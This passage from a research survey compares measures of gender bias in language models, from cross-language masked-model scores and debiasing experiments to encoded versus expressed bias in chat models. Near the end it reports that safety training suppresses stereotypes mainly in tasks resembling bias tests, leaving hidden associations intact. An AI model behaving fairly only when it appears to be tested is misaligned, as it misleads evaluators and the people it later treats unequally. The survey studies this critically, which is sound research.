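| English | 50.4 | 45.5 | 75.2 | 62.8% |
| Chinese | 46.4 | 53.2 | 89.6 | 63.7% |
| German | 52.3 | 55.4 | 44.7 | 48.9% |
| Portuguese | 51.8 | 61.0 | 73.4 | 65.9% |
| Spanish | 41.7 | 50.7 | 72.3 | 66.3% |

In English, one measure shows a bias towards women and another shows a bias towards men, although both use the same sentence pairs. In German, the two directions are reversed. Portuguese is the only language in which all three scores show a bias in the same direction.

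Both English results can be true, because "he" may be more probable than "she" in the blank while the model predicts the rest of the sentence slightly better with "she". The single-word score also closely follows the balance of male and female sentences in the talks. German, the only language with more female sentences than male ones, scores below 50. Yu and colleagues therefore consider the score unreliable on an unbalanced collection of texts.

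They also repeated the multilingual test by Kaneko and colleagues, which had used only about a quarter of the available sentences and had found a preference for men in Chinese, German, Portuguese and Spanish. When they used all the sentences, the same method showed a preference for women in all four languages.

These scores measure whether a model prefers male or female words overall, so they can't confirm or contradict an adjective list. A model could choose "he" and "she" equally often and still describe men and women very differently. The results show that two reasonable measures can differ on the direction of bias, much as the choice of deviation measure can change which adjective ranks first.

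### Vectors, pronouns and occupations

A stronger test of the link between internal bias and behaviour is to change a model and see whether both change together. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) did this in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They trained RoBERTa on original and altered versions of the texts for two tasks: working out whom a pronoun refers to, and guessing a person's occupation from a biography. They then measured how easily a small program could extract gender from the model's vectors. For comparison, they used CEAT, a test of associations between vectors that is related to SEAT.

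The table shows R², the share of the variation in the task's bias that each internal measure accounts for:

| Bias in the task | Ease of extracting gender | CEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns: accuracy gap between stereotypical and reversed sentences | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Occupations: how closely gender gaps follow the share of women in each job | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Occupations, after retraining the final layer | 0.30 | 0.05 |

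An R² of 0.82 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.91, and an R² of 0.05 to about 0.21. The internal measure therefore predicts bias very well in one task and hardly at all in the other.

The high correlation for pronouns largely reflects the difference between two clusters of training texts, those with gender swaps and those without. Training on gender-swapped text reduced the average accuracy gap from about 7 points to just over 2 and made gender harder to extract. Removing names did neither. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the measure could rank a varied set of models.

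The occupation task shows why a biased model can look fair. Training on equal numbers of men and women in each occupation cut the bias score from 0.76 to 0.32, but gender remained almost as easy to extract. Orgad and colleagues then froze the language model and retrained only the final layer, which chooses the occupation, on the original biographies. The score rose to 0.70. Most of the improvement had been in the final layer, so anyone reusing the language model for another task would have lost it. The gender-swapped pronoun models kept more of their improvement. Their gap after retraining was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the untreated model.

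Agreement between measures also depends on the text used. Orgad and Belinkov found that ease of extraction accounted for 57% of the variation in another measure of occupation bias when they measured both on biographies, but 2.5% when they measured extraction on the pronoun sentences instead. By analogy, adjectives generated for politicians' names are more likely to predict how a model handles news about politicians than how it sorts job applications. Nobody has tested either link with the published lists.

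Studies of bias reduction often do not test models on tasks. Orgad and Belinkov examined 36 papers and found that many reported only internal measures, although they give the share as a third in one part of their paper and a majority in another.

### When the gender cue has little effect

Templates with "she" or "the woman" rely on the model using that cue when it processes the rest of the sentence. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested this assumption on a Dutch BERT model they trained from scratch on 508 books. They first found the direction in the model's vectors that best separates words for men from words for women. It classified gendered words correctly about 92% of the time.

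They then used 5,148 sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" (the woman is a plumber) and checked whether the vector for the occupation was on the male or the female side. Here "correct" means that it matched the person in the sentence:

| Person | Form of the occupation | Fits the stereotype | Goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | general | 93% | 40% |
| Woman | general | 60% | 9% |
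| Woman | female ending | 97% | 83% |
| All sentences | | 82.5% | 43.7% |

When a woman had a typically male occupation, the vector was on the male side 91% of the time unless the occupation had a female ending. Klein and colleagues interpret this as a male default, but that explains only part of the pattern, because the vectors for men in typically female occupations were on the female side 60% of the time.

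If the adjectives generated for "he is [blank]" and "she is [blank]" differ little, the model may describe men and women alike, or the pronoun may barely affect its prediction. Names are even less reliable cues, since the model has to have learned the person's gender. A researcher could check whether it has by seeing if it chooses the right pronoun in a template such as "[name] said that [blank] would resign". If it often chose the wrong one, similar adjectives for men and women would be weak evidence of equal treatment.

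The Dutch result applies to adjectives only by analogy. Klein and colleagues examined the vector of an unmasked occupation word, which already has strong associations of its own. A blank has no such associations to weaken the effect of a gendered pronoun or noun, and the Spanish models' many body adjectives for women show that this effect can be strong. The Dutch model was also trained on only 26 million words, less than 1% of the text used for the original BERT, and a larger model might make better use of context.

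### A low score after further training

*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* reports one of the largest reductions in a bias score. The researchers put 60 occupations into 51 sentences such as "[blank] dreams of being a good engineer" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the blank. For each occupation, they averaged the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities over all the sentences. They then averaged the absolute values over the occupations.

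BERT Base scored 1.27, which means one pronoun was typically about 2.4 times as probable as the other. The researchers trained it further on 6,848 news sentences, half of them gender-swapped copies of the other half. The score fell to 0.08, a ratio of about 1.06. A similar treatment reduced the score for men's and women's first names from 1.37 to 0.44.

This is a real change in the model, but the test closely resembles the training. The researchers trained the model on news sentences that contained "he" or "she" and one of the 60 occupations used in the score. They also trained a separate version for each type of gendered word, and don't report whether the version trained on "he" and "she" improved on names. Testing on occupations left out of the training would have shown whether the effect extends beyond the 60.

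The formula can also hide differences. If "he" were four times as probable as "she" in half of the sentences about engineers, and a quarter as probable in the other half, the logarithms would cancel and engineers would score zero. Taking the absolute value of each occupation's score prevents cancellation between occupations, but sentences about the same occupation can still cancel.

The study includes two further checks. In the first, the researchers hid the occupation and left the pronoun visible. The gender differences shrank there too, but this check used the same sentences and occupations. In the second, they trained the models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy hardly changed (from 92.3% to 92.4% for BERT Base), so the model could still do the task, but this check did not measure whether it treats men and women alike.

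A low score on these sentences therefore doesn't show that the bias is gone, and it doesn't directly measure bias in adjectives. The retrained model might give "he" and "she" equal probability beside "engineer" and still generate "beautiful" mostly for women. Comparing the adjectives it generates for politicians' names before and after the training would show whether that bias remains. It would also be worth checking whether the training had harmed other abilities, since Zakizadeh and colleagues found that gender-swapped training made BERT worse at choosing the right gender when the context makes it clear.

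### Expressed and encoded bias

Bias can also disappear from a model's answers while the associations behind it remain. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues studied this in three chat models in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (2026). They gave the models openings such as "My friend is an electrician" and counted how many of 60 continuations made the person female or male. The score is the number of female continuations minus male ones, divided by 60. With 3 female and 57 male continuations, it would be −0.90.

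After the researchers trained Llama 3.1 on more than 12,000 examples designed to reduce gender bias, its score for electricians was −0.17. Neutral continuations count as balanced, so this score could come from 25 male, 15 female and 20 neutral continuations, or from 10 male, 50 neutral and no female ones.

Inside the model, the link between occupations and gender had weakened but was still detectable. When the researchers asked for a description typical of the 1950s, the bias in the continuations returned to about its original level. This is weak evidence of hidden bias, because the request called for stereotypes and a fair model could also know what people used to say. The bedtime stories are better evidence, because the instructions for writing them didn't mention gender, yet the training had not reduced gender bias in stories about people in the same occupations.

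The researchers also tested whether the model uses these internal associations. Before the extra training, removing the gender direction from the model's vectors cut the difference between occupations from 0.44 to 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1. The associations therefore helped produce the biased continuations.

Bouchouchi and colleagues found a strong correlation between encoded and expressed bias, unlike most earlier studies. They attribute this to using identical texts for both measurements, which fits what Orgad and Belinkov found with biographies. But they also compared occupations within one model, while Delobelle and colleagues compared whole models. Both measures could show a stronger link with women for nurses than for electricians in every model, yet differ on which model is most biased.

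Studies of chat models give another reason not to rely on one type of test. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that safety training suppresses stereotypes mainly in tasks that look like bias tests. In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), safety training reduced Llama 3's explicit racial bias from 49.6% to 8.1% but increased its implicit associations between "black" and negative words.

These findings apply to masked models only by analogy, since the models in the adjective studies were not trained as chat models. A similar gap is possible, though, because a masked model computes its adjectives from the vector at the blank, and that vector can contain the person's gender without making "beautiful" or "bold" any more probable. A program that uses the same model to sort applications or news stories could still use that gender information, as the occupation classifier did after its final layer was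 retrained.
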